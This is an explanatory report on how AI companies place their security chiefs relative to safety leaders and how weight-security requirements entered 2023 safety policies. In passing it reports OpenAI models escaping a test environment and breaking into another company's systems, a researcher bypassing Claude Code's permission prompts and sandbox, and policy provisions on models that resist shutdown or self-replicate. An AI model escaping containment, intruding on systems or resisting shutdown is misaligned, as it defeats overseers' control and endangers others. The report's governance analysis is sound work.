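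### Brockman's other jobs

Brockman's responsibilities grew quickly after security reportedly moved to him. In March he was running the expansion of OpenAI's computing capacity. On April 3, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that he would also take over the product organization while Simo was on medical leave. Simo stepped down in July, and Brockman kept the product teams and took on go-to-market strategy. By August he ran consumer products, enterprise products, core infrastructure, advertising and growth, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. He still reported to Altman, according to The Information's July organization chart.

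Cybersecurity became one of the things Greg Brockman was selling. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* describes a long blog post of advice for security teams that he published in August. He had a ChatGPT agent check his own website, where it found thirteen problems in about fifteen minutes and then spent roughly an hour fixing them. He also wrote that OpenAI's models sort almost all of the company's security alerts before a person sees them. In the same post, he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking abilities, after some of them broke into another company's systems.

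OpenAI's next chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, came from the cybersecurity company Wiz. In September Brockman was due to speak to 300 security leaders at OpenAI's headquarters and announce that operators of critical infrastructure would get wider access to the company's tools, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*. By November The Information had covered the push into security in *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

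This business could improve OpenAI's own defenses. The security team can try new tools before any customer does, and its manager has a commercial reason to give it the computing power to run them. A public breach would also be very embarrassing for a company that sells security. On November 2, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint", in which its staff and researchers from Cathedral, a partner firm, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's systems.

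However, customers buy the product to protect their own networks, which is a different job from stopping a foreign intelligence service from copying model weights. If spies stole the weights and kept quiet about it, sales would not suffer. The product business may also compete with the CISO for people. Someone who can find flaws in OpenAI's servers can also improve a security product, and only the product brings in revenue. Knight went from building the internal team to leading Aardvark, though he stayed in charge of security, at least in title.

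### Whether the same arguments apply to security

Chen's case for integration applies to security at least as well as it does to safety. Some of RAND's strongest measures are physical, such as the hardware limits on outgoing data, and designing these into a data center is much cheaper than adding them later. A CISO inside the scaling organization can see the plans and ask its engineers for changes before anyone orders the equipment. This is probably a good argument for the move, though OpenAI does not appear to have made it.

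The independence objection also applies, but only to some disputes. Researchers who want easier access to the weights work for Chen, and the CISO reportedly works for Brockman. Neither executive can overrule the other, so a serious disagreement about, say, a two-person approval rule would still go to Altman. In this respect security is more independent than safety, which now reports to the head of the division it is supposed to restrain.

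The CISO has much less independence from the people who build data centers and launch products. Suppose a new data center is due to open in June, and the CISO wants an extra month to test the limits on outgoing data. Brockman is responsible for both the opening date and the security of the site, so he can decide without anyone outside his organization knowing about the request. When the CISO reported to Altman, the same request would have led to a disagreement between two of Altman's direct reports, and Altman would have had to decide.

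The problem grew after March, although the security team's reporting line did not change again. When Brockman ran only the scaling organization, a product chief who wanted an exemption from a security rule had to ask a different executive. Brockman has also been the product chief since April and responsible for sales strategy since July. The public criticism in July was about safety's independence from research. The fact that security reports to the executive with the most deadlines has attracted much less attention, perhaps because nobody has confirmed it on the record.

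If OpenAI has made no unannounced changes since the summer, then as of December 2026 Jain reports to Glaese, Glaese reports to Chen, and the CISO reports to Brockman. Some of the company's most urgent work requires both Chen's and Brockman's organizations. After its models escaped their test environment, OpenAI promised stricter alignment requirements, more isolated test environments, and tighter control over access to model weights. Chen's organization is responsible for the alignment requirements, and Brockman's is presumably responsible for most of the rest. If the two executives disagree about which work should come first, or whose computing budget it should use, only Altman can settle the matter.

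## Security reporting lines at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Anthropic's security team reports to the technology chief, while the chief scientist has overseen work on its safety policy. At Google DeepMind, the head of security signs announcements of the safety policy alongside the safety leaders, but who manages him is less clear. Meta and Microsoft have each given one executive part of the responsibility for both security and safety policy.

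### Anthropic's security leaders

Jason Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023. A speaker's page from the software company Databricks, *Jason Clinton*, describes him as Anthropic's first chief information security officer (CISO). He came from Google, where he had spent more than a decade and had most recently led security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser. He worked there on defending against "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled attackers, often working for a state, who get into a network and stay there.

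Jason Clinton oversaw detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT at Anthropic, according to the biography in Foresight Institute's *Jason Clinton*. Overseeing IT is unusual, since CISOs more often work for whoever runs it. Clinton therefore didn't have to persuade a separate IT chief before changing how employees log in or what they can install on a laptop.

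The same biography says Clinton promotes the security team's work "to uphold Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy", so that the company has suitable security in place as it develops and releases models. Read literally, this makes keeping the policy's safety commitments a large part of the team's purpose, beyond ordinary company defense. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, five months after Clinton arrived.

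Clinton was still Anthropic's CISO on April 23, 2025, when *AI employees with ‘memories’ and company passwords are a year away* (Nolan, 2025) reported his forecast that AI "virtual employees" could arrive within about a year. Later that year Anthropic hired Vitaly Gudanets as CISO and made Clinton his deputy (Hill, *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*). Gudanets had been CISO at Netflix for nearly four years, after more than a decade at Google, where he rose to vice president of security engineering. He wrote on LinkedIn that he would strengthen Anthropic's defenses, protect its research and support safe AI development.

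The Stack noted that the appointment followed the discovery of bugs in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A researcher, Elad Beber, had used them to read sensitive files, bypass permission prompts and escape the restrictions meant to contain the tool. The timing doesn't show that the bugs prompted the hire. The bugs were also in a product that customers run, which is a different security problem from someone copying the model weights.

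It is unclear how the two men divide the work. Databricks lists Clinton as deputy CISO but says he guides strategy in the same five areas as when he was CISO. Its wording is almost the same as that published by OASIS (2025), a technical standards body, when he was CISO and a candidate for its board. He may have kept much of his old job, or his Databricks biography may be out of date.

### Anthropic's security team under the technology chief

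In late 2025 Anthropic also hired a chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, who had held the same post at the payments company Stripe. Anthropic announced that Patil would oversee engineering "across product, compute, infrastructure, inference, data science, and security". Inference means running finished models for customers. Anthropic said the aim was to scale Claude, its model, to meet demand from businesses.

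This is the clearest public statement of where Anthropic's security team sits. It doesn't mention Gudanets, so he could report to Patil directly or through another manager. It also doesn't say whether security was under Patil's predecessor, Sam McCandlish, so the only change for the security team when Patil arrived may have been a new boss.

The announcement lists security among six engineering functions that help the company sell more, while Clinton's biography says the team upholds the safety policy. The descriptions differ partly because Anthropic wrote the announcement for business customers, whereas the biography introduces a speaker at events, some of them about AI safety. They are also compatible, since a company can judge its security team against a safety policy and still have that team report to engineering. But when the policy requires something expensive, the request for money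 goes to Patil's organization.

Other people have handled Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy itself. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was working on the policy. Anthropic gave his title only as "a member of the technical staff" and said he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. In October 2024, Kaplan had also become the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who makes sure the policy is carried out.

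At Anthropic, the people who work on the requirements and the people who have to meet them appear to have different managers. If the policy staff want the two-person rule for a model that can help with nerve agents, Patil can have the access tool built, because the infrastructure engineers also report to him.

Patil's engineers have other work, though, and the access tool may wait if they are also adding capacity for a large customer. Gudanets can object only to the executive who set those priorities. Kaplan could object from outside that reporting line, but no manager below the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is known to be above both Kaplan and Patil, so Amodei might have to settle the disagreement.

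The arrangement resembles OpenAI's, where the security team reportedly works for the executive who runs infrastructure and products, but Anthropic may benefit from separating security from much of its research. When Patil arrived, McCandlish became chief architect, in charge of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), research productivity, and the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic listed these separately from Patil's responsibilities. If McCandlish doesn't report to Patil, many of the researchers who handle the raw weights work outside the organization that guards them. A researcher who wants an exemption from the two-person rule would then have to ask the staff of another executive, who would lose little by refusing. A product manager could ask Patil, who is also responsible for the product.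 Security would therefore be better protected against pressure from researchers than from customers.

A recruiting guide for Anthropic security jobs, hosted outside the company's website, gives some idea of the team's daily work. It lists groups for application, infrastructure and developer security; identity and secrets; intrusion detection and investigation; hardware; and compliance and IT. The identity group owns the systems that protect model weights, customer data and training datasets. The hardware groups check that a server's firmware and operating system haven't been altered before anyone trusts the machine. None of the listed groups does alignment research, tests models for dangerous capabilities or builds safeguards against misuse.

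According to the guide, the infrastructure group also works closely with its partners to make sure that "security is never a blocker for new compute environments", while keeping defenses strong. RAND, by contrast, wants a company at SL4 to have a security team that can refuse to compromise when others push back. A team may be able to do both if it joins a project early enough to have its controls ready by the opening date, and the guide is only recruiting material, written to attract engineers who like building things. Still, if the controls aren't ready in time, somebody has to choose between delaying the opening and going ahead without them, and a team that has promised never to be a blocker will find it harder to argue for a delay.

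### Google DeepMind's head of security

Google bought DeepMind, a London research lab, in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain division in April 2023. John Flynn, usually known as Four, has been the combined lab's vice president of security since May 2024. His profile in SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* gives his title as vice president of security and privacy. He was previously a CISO at Amazon and at Uber and director of information security at Facebook, and he managed Google's security operations team between 2005 and 2011.

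Flynn told SecurityWeek that his engineering background lets him connect risk with what developers are trying to do. His team includes scientists, and some of the work he describes is on products, such as tools that find weaknesses in code and repair them automatically. His specialists may therefore be needed for both products and the company's own security, as at OpenAI.

SecurityWeek doesn't name Flynn's manager, and the other evidence is mixed. His title is at DeepMind, and when the laboratory revised its safety policy in 2025, it listed him among the leaders of the work, alongside its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. That suggests he is part of DeepMind's own management. But many of the defenses he relies on belong to the parent company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of that policy, bases its assurance about security on tests of "security infrastructure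 at Google". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, notes that the policy now refers to "Google" where earlier versions said "Google DeepMind".

DeepMind could use the defenses of its parent company, Google, which foreign intelligence services have targeted for many years. Anthropic and OpenAI had to build most of their defenses while they were growing. However, DeepMind's head of security has to rely on people who report to someone else for some of the work.

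Who settles a dispute depends on which of the two possible reporting lines is the real one. Suppose Flynn wants a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold a new model's weights. If he reports to Hassabis, and another part of Google runs those servers, the first manager above both sides is likely to be Google's chief executive, who has many other decisions to make. If Flynn reports to Google's central security organization, he may get the hardware more easily, but someone outside DeepMind would have to settle any disagreement with DeepMind's safety leaders, for example about which models need the limit.

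DeepMind also has no single head of safety. Anca Dragan leads AI safety and alignment, and Helen King leads responsibility. Allan Dafoe has helped lead work on the safety policy. If two of them make conflicting requests of the security team, Flynn needs Hassabis or an agreed procedure to decide which one to follow.

### Who signs the Frontier Safety Framework

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's equivalent of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, called critical capability levels, and matches them with protections. Since the first version, one of the two main kinds of protection has been security against model theft, so the head of security has a stake in what the framework says.

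*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the framework's first version on May 17, 2024. It credited DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team with coordinating the work across departments. No security leader signed the announcement. Flynn had started only that month, which may explain why he did not sign, and security staff could have contributed without signing.

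The second version followed in February 2025 and was mainly about security. It recommended a level of protection against theft for each dangerous capability, with particularly high levels for models that could speed up AI research. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) credited five people with developing the update under the leadership of nine others. Flynn was one of the nine, along with Hassabis, Dragan, King, Dafoe and the general counsel, Tom Lue. Vijay Bolina, DeepMind's CISO before Flynn arrived, was listed as one of 33 further contributors.

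Safety and legal staff spoke publicly for that version, although it was largely about security. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) quoted Lue, whom it also described as head of governance, and King. They mostly discussed how new reasoning models change testing. The quotes are weak evidence of who was in charge, since a reporter chooses which ones to use.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced a third version of DeepMind's framework, whose main changes had little to do with theft. It added a capability level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, and it said more about models that might resist being changed or shut down. Flynn, the head of security, is named first. The order may mean nothing, but his name on rules about manipulation and misalignment suggests that DeepMind treats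 him as one of the owners of the whole policy, not only as the person who carries out its security clauses. Clinton's biography at Anthropic describes a more limited relationship, in which the security team upholds a policy that is mainly someone else's.

Signing an announcement doesn't give someone the authority to stop a launch. DeepMind updated the framework again in April 2026, this time without a press release. The new version recommends stronger security for models that could be seriously misused, including staff dedicated to insider threats, background checks for people with sensitive access, and 24-hour incident response. Flynn's team presumably has to deliver much of this, with help from the rest of Google. The framework also allows a model to proceed with security below the recommended level if "we otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, for example because it matches the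 security of other models with similar capabilities.

The GovAI commentary supports the higher security standard but criticizes the new governance section as thin. According to the commentary, the section says that Google has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems, but it leaves out who makes which decision, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

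Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The council discusses safety and security priorities together, but it only offers views and recommendations. The report's description of the Launch Review forum doesn't list its members. If Flynn has a vote there, he could vote against releasing the nerve-agent model because the insider controls weren't ready. If he only sends the forum a report, other people would decide how much weight to give his objection.

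### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta has come close to having one executive over both safety and security, if safety means work against harmful posts, fake accounts and organized manipulation on its social networks. Meta calls that work integrity, and Guy Rosen was vice president of integrity for several years before becoming the company's CISO in 2022. The two jobs overlap because content moderators and security investigators both have to deal with threats such as networks of fake accounts run by foreign governments.

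That experience carries over only partly to AI models. Integrity staff know how people misuse a service and how to catch them, which is useful for building misuse safeguards. But integrity work doesn't involve testing whether a model can help with a nerve agent, or deciding how closely to guard the weights of one that can. Anyone can download the weights of some Meta models, so those weights don't need to be kept secret. Rosen's career shows that one person can move from integrity work to work on these AI risks, but not that Meta's AI safety researchers and its security team have shared a manager.

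In 2024, after state-backed hackers had broken into its systems, Microsoft appointed a group of deputy CISOs, each responsible for a division or a technology. They sit on a council under the CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy. The deputy CISO for artificial intelligence, Yonatan Zunger, has also led work that Microsoft calls AI safety and security. On paper, his role is the closest any of these companies comes to making one person responsible for both security and AI safety.

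However, Microsoft uses "AI security" to mean more than protection against theft. Much of it concerns attackers who trick a model through the documents or web pages it reads. Someone can be responsible for both safety and security in this sense without controlling the servers that hold the weights. Zunger isn't responsible for all the safety work either, because Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI sets rules for how the company builds and uses the technology. But a deputy CISO has an advantage over safety leaders elsewhere who worry about theft. Zunger sits on the same council as the CISO, so Zunger doesn't have to take a complaint about poorly guarded weights from a research division to an engineering one.

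At xAI, Elon Musk has the final say in any dispute between security and safety staff. He founded the company and runs SpaceX, which acquired it in February 2026. The table below does not name the heads of security and safety under him. Those blanks, and the missing managers for Meta and Microsoft, are gaps in the research, not evidence that the companies keep this information secret.

### The companies compared

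The "first common superior" in the table is the lowest manager known to be above both the security leader and the safety leader. A chief executive is above everyone, so listing one means only that no lower common manager is known.

| Company | Security leader | Immediate superior | Safety leader | First common superior | Date | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Vitaly Gudanets, CISO | Rahul Patil, or a manager under him | Jared Kaplan, for the Responsible Scaling Policy | Dario Amodei at the latest | 2025 | Good for Patil's oversight of security and for Kaplan; the rest is inference |
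| Google DeepMind | Four Flynn, vice president of security and privacy | Unclear: DeepMind or Google's central security | Shared, with Anca Dragan in charge of safety and alignment | Demis Hassabis, or Google's chief executive | 2024 to 2026 | Good for names and signatures, weak for reporting lines |
| Meta | Guy Rosen, CISO from 2022 | Not researched | Not researched for AI models; Rosen earlier ran content safety | Not researched | 2022 | Limited to job titles, possibly out of date |
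| Microsoft | Igor Tsyganskiy, CISO | Not researched | Yonatan Zunger, for part of the work | Possibly Tsyganskiy, for Zunger's part | 2024 | Limited to job titles, possibly out of date |
| xAI | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Elon Musk at the latest | 2026 | Inference from his position |
| OpenAI | Dane Stuckey, CISO | Greg Brockman, reportedly | Saachi Jain, interim head of Safety Systems | Sam Altman | March 2026 for security, July 2026 for safety | Good for safety; press summaries only for security |

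## How security requirements entered safety policies in 2023, and whom they made responsible

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would guard unreleased model weights like their most valuable trade secrets. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further, with policies that required stronger security once a model became dangerous enough. Safety researchers did most of the known work on these policies, and their tests would determine when the requirement took effect, but the security teams had to meet it. OpenAI also had its security team judge whether the requirement had been met, while Anthropic didn't clearly assign that judgment to anyone.

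### A survey and a set of promises

Between April 26 and May 8, 2023, researchers at GovAI asked 92 experts what companies aiming for human-level AI should do to reduce risk. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports 51 replies, 25 of them from people at AI companies. The respondents rated 50 practices and gave high ratings to those about security.

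| Practice | Respondents who agreed | Respondents who rated it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for responding to security incidents | 97% | 39 |
| Protection against state and industrial espionage | 97% | 38 |
| Sharing information about threats with other companies | 92% | 38 |
| Security that eventually matches or exceeds that of intelligence agencies | 88% | 51 |
| At least two people for critical decisions about models | 84% | 38 |
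| Following security standards adapted to AI | 78% | 51 |
| Tracking every copy of a powerful model's weights | 77% | 39 |

The statement about intelligence agencies also said that a company's security should be proportional to its models' capabilities, the idea behind the policies that followed a few months later. People at AI companies supported the statement a little less than people at nonprofits and think tanks (1.28 versus 1.73 on a scale from −2 to 2), but the groups were too small to conclude much from the difference.

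The statements left out most of what a company would have to decide, including deadlines and which executive should be responsible for security. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. One statement proposed a chief risk officer, and another proposed an internal audit team independent of management. Most respondents supported both ideas, but neither statement was specifically about security.

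Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, who had only just joined the company, is among the 33 survey respondents who let the researchers publish their names. The others named include Jason Matheny, the head of RAND; Holden Karnofsky, who later worked on Anthropic's safety policy; and Lewis Ho, Rohin Shah and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who later helped write their company's policy. The remaining 18 respondents are anonymous and may include more security staff.

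In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. A notice from the privacy group EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the third of the eight commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to give access to model weights only to employees whose jobs required it, to run a program for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment.

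The commitment describes the weights as "core intellectual property", which gives a company too weak a reason to protect a dangerous model. Suppose the developer of the nerve-agent model would lose $100 million in sales if the model were stolen. If it cared only about its property, it would spend no more than that to prevent the theft, even if the thief could kill thousands of people, because most of that harm would fall on others.

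The White House text also treats safety and security separately. It puts testing for biological and chemical risks under safety and protecting the weights under security, and it doesn't require stronger protection when testing shows that a model is dangerous. The same security promise covers every future model more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals, however dangerous the model turns out to be. The text doesn't name a responsible executive or anyone to check the company's work. It also lists no individual authors, so it is unclear whether security staff contributed.

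A few days later, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) gave more detailed recommendations. It called for "two-party control", which is similar to the two-person rule but stricter. Nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access has to ask a coworker for it, give a business reason and accept a time limit. Anthropic wanted this on every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying a frontier model, and wrote that even young companies could manage it. It also wanted governments to require secure software practices from the AI companies they buy from. Federal purchasing rules had already pushed software companies to invest in such practices after 2021.

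The post has no named author, but its engineering detail suggests that Clinton's team wrote it or helped write it. If so, it was the only document that summer to come largely from security staff. Anthropic admitted in the post that security can interfere with productivity and that companies are tempted to give it a low priority, but didn't say who at Anthropic would settle such a conflict or how dangerous a model had to be before its protection had to increase.

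### Security as a condition for building more capable models

Anthropic based the security appendix of its September 2023 safety policy on a draft of RAND's report on model weights. Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs were still working on the report when Anthropic consulted them. Outside security specialists therefore supplied much of the policy's technical content before other people could read their evidence.

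A first version of the RAND report, public by late 2023, described about 40 ways to steal model weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Nevo told VentureBeat that he wasn't worried about the models of the day, but companies were "not on track" to protect their weights from the attackers they would face in a few years.

Some researchers doubted that leaked weights were much of a danger. A policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others, quoted in VentureBeat, argued that openly available weights reduce market concentration and make research easier, and described the evidence that they add to existing risks as quite limited. Clinton partly agreed, saying that the open models of the time did not pose the risks Anthropic was most concerned about. Basing security requirements on a model's capabilities partly addresses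 this objection, because a company doesn't have to pay for extreme security until its tests suggest that a theft would be dangerous.

ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR, had worked out how such a requirement might operate. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and advising on the tests. ARC Evals published its own proposal a week later, on September 26.

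METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to state which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improve. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the developer can't prevent users from getting that help, it shouldn't deploy the model, even internally. If it can't prevent theft of the model's weights, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough.

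This gives security a much larger role than the White House commitments did. Under ARC Evals' proposal, poor security is a reason to stop building more capable models, rather than a broken promise about trade secrets. ARC Evals also asks how outsiders could verify that a developer keeps its commitments, and how to prevent rushed changes to the policy. The proposal doesn't assign any of this to a security chief.

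ARC Evals credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Christiano is an alignment researcher, and none of the three was known for running corporate security. But they were specifying what security had to achieve, not how, and that arguably requires knowing more about the models than about servers.

On October 27, just before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British government published its own list of good practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The document calls security controls "key underpinnings for the safety of an AI system" and warns that merely possessing some models may be dangerous. It suggests that companies might need stronger security before their own staff use a model, and that they should prepare to pause if protections aren't ready.

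The British paper also went further than the earlier documents on who should answer for such decisions. It suggested that boards sign off on these policies, and that companies make named individuals accountable for key decisions and separate the roles within risk management. The government didn't require any of this. It described the paper as a menu of ideas gathered with help from companies, academics and civil society, and named no individual contributors.

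The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reports that AI companies published their safety policies the same day, at the request of Britain's technology secretary. The policies contained little new about securing model weights. Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* referred readers to the company's July post. OpenAI repeated the White House commitment almost word for word, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat.

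### What Anthropic's policy required

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) divided protections into two groups. Deployment measures, such as classifiers, reduce the harm people can do by using a model. Containment measures reduce the risk of merely having the model, and at ASL-3 they consist mainly of security.

Anthropic classed Claude 2, its best model at the time, as ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. ASL-2 security had to stop opportunistic attackers. Anthropic repeated the White House commitment and applied it to the weights it already had. An appendix added visitor logs, regular security training for all employees, and strict rules for copying weights within the company's network.

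ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. For such a model, Anthropic had to make non-state attackers unlikely to succeed in stealing it, and make theft costly for states. The requirement for non-state attackers excluded about ten groups with resources similar to a government's. The security standard was close to what RAND later called SL3.

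Most of the ASL-3 appendix is standard security practice. It calls for storing sensitive weights centrally and giving staff a managed tool to use them without downloading them. It also calls for insider threat programs with multi-person controls, a permanent internal team that practices breaking in, and funding for "substantial capacity". A CISO who couldn't get money for the night staff that multi-person controls require could cite the company's own safety policy.

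However, the appendix would have been hard to use as a checklist. Anthropic called it a preview of key measures and promised a fuller list after RAND's report came out. "Unlikely" and "significant expense" had no numerical definitions, so it mattered who would decide whether the company met the standard.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic promised to have ASL-3 security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, but the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse only had to be ready before anyone used the model. Research would therefore stop if security was late, whereas a delay in a misuse safeguard such as a classifier would only postpone use. This order makes sense because someone could steal a model before its release.

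Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It would also test them every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute, so that a model was unlikely to go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

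Suppose the nerve-agent model is halfway through training when it passes one of these early-warning tests. The security team has moved the weights to a central store, but some engineers can still download them. If all the ASL-3 controls were ready, Anthropic could activate them and continue. Because they aren't, it pauses training while staff check whether the test was too cautious. If it was, they write a better test and update the policy before resuming. If the model is close to ASL-3, training can't resume until the missing security controls are in place.

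At that point the CISO would have more influence than almost any reporting line would give them. Researchers who had complained about waiting forty minutes for access would have to wait for the security team to finish. They would have good reason to lend it engineers, but also to argue that the controls were already strong enough. The policy doesn't specify who would decide whether they were.

Anthropic promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. A pledge to pause would be hard to keep if a few months without a new model could bankrupt the company. Under the policy, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as possible. ARC Evals' proposal has a somewhat wider exception.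 A developer could continue if other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing it, as long as it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the CISO

Anthropic made one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for making sure the company followed the whole policy, including the security clauses. Every quarter, the officer had to report progress and any deficiencies to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its board. The officer had to report substantial failures sooner.

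New York's rule for financial companies has the CISO report to the board, whereas Anthropic's policy has another officer report on the CISO's work. If the security team is behind schedule, the board can hear about it from someone who doesn't run the team and has less reason to downplay the delay. But the officer may know much less about servers than the CISO does, and the policy doesn't provide a way to check what the CISO says, for example that engineers can no longer download the weights.

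The officer probably came closest to being responsible for judging Anthropic's security, because making sure that a company carries out a policy would normally include checking whether it has met the requirements. But the policy gives the officer no explicit power to declare security inadequate or to stop a training run. The policy also promises employees an anonymous way to report violations, though only by the time the company reaches ASL-3. An engineer who still had a forbidden copy of the weights could have used that channel to tell someone outside the security team.

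The policy mentions the CISO by title in only one place, the procedure for a serious mistake. If a model had passed the next danger level during training before the matching containment measures were ready, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. A group including the CISO and the chief executive would then decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights.

It's reasonable to have the CISO in that meeting. The capability testers can say how much the model would help someone make a nerve agent, but the CISO knows how likely someone is to steal it in the next month. If the risk of theft is low, the company might keep the weights in a locked store while it improves its defenses. If the risk is high, deletion may be the only safe choice, even though it would destroy work that could have cost tens of millions of dollars. The Responsible Scaling Officer isn't on the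 short list of people to call, although the policy allows others to be included.

Clinton also had influence that didn't come from the policy. In late 2023, VentureBeat described him as one of only three senior leaders who reported to Dario Amodei, at a company of roughly 300 people. He said he spent almost half his time protecting the file that held the weights, and that the file was getting more security resources than anything else. If the policy had forced a pause that winter, he could have asked Amodei for help directly. By the time Rahul Patil became technology chief in late 2025, Anthropic had placed security under that post.

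Changing the policy required board approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On paper, this protected the security requirement from a chief executive who wanted to move faster. It offered less protection against a loose reading of the requirement, because management could decide that existing controls already made theft "unlikely" without changing the policy.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

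OpenAI published a trial version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on December 18, 2023. It tracks four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting on their own. It rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical.

Each model gets two scores for each risk, a "pre-mitigation" score without its safeguards and a "post-mitigation" score with them. For the pre-mitigation score, testers may fine-tune the model for misuse to find out the worst it can do. OpenAI may release a model that scores high before mitigation if it scores medium after.

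OpenAI's policy bases security requirements on a model's risk score before mitigation, which measures how dangerous the model is without its safeguards. Once any risk reaches high on this score, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company promises security designed to prevent anyone from getting around the safeguards by stealing the model. The policy therefore accounts for the safeguards' dependence on security.

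The framework gives more detail than Anthropic's policy about who does what. The Preparedness team runs the tests, forecasts future risks and sends a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board. The advisory group assesses the evidence and recommends a response. "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they choose, makes the decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 keeps this basic order, with the board's Safety and Security Committee overseeing the decisions.

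OpenAI's leadership also appointed the advisory group's members and chair, after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, though leadership could reappoint people. The framework says the group should draw on expertise from across the company but doesn't reserve a place for the head of security. It also says that the group could not "filibuster" a decision by withholding its recommendation, and that leadership could act without it.

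The security clause requires controls to be in place "as assessed and implemented by the Security team". OpenAI therefore gave two of the four roles to the same team, which both builds the controls and decides whether they are good enough. Less than two months earlier, the British government had suggested separating roles within risk management.

This arrangement kept knowledge of the systems' weak points within a small group. But the team's manager would want to hear that the work was finished, especially if a launch depended on it. Someone in Preparedness who doubted the assessment could raise it with the advisory group, but the framework gave that person no right to inspect the controls.

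In the framework, OpenAI promises that independent third parties will audit the risk scores "and corresponding mitigations", as often as the advisory group decides or when leadership or the board asks. These audits could cover protection against theft, because OpenAI lists containment measures among its mitigations elsewhere in the document. But their stated purpose is to make sure the company reports its results accurately, and OpenAI describes auditors repeating the tests or reviewing the test methods, neither of which would reveal a forgotten copy of the weights on a research server.

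The security requirement is also weaker than the rules for release. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose post-mitigation score is too high. It promises better security by the time a model reaches "high", but it doesn't say what happens if the security team isn't ready, or what class of attacker the security must stop. Its examples of possible measures include a short list of people with access, restricted computing environments and a higher priority for security work.

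Mądry, who led the Preparedness team, described the thresholds in a statement for a US Senate forum as triggers for "changes to our security, development, and deployment processes". The team could start changes to security, but other people had to complete them.

### OpenAI's persuasion example

OpenAI ended the framework with two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model has a high pre-mitigation risk for persuasion. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to produce material as persuasive as that of someone who changes opinion across a whole country.

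The team puts the new score and the evidence for it in its monthly report. When the chair of the advisory group accepts the evidence, OpenAI can't release the model until its safeguards reduce the risk to medium, and it has to prevent theft by the relevant attackers, who probably include foreign disinformation groups. This is the closest anyone comes to setting a specific security requirement. The framework set the general rule months earlier, and the safety process has now added an attacker to defend against.

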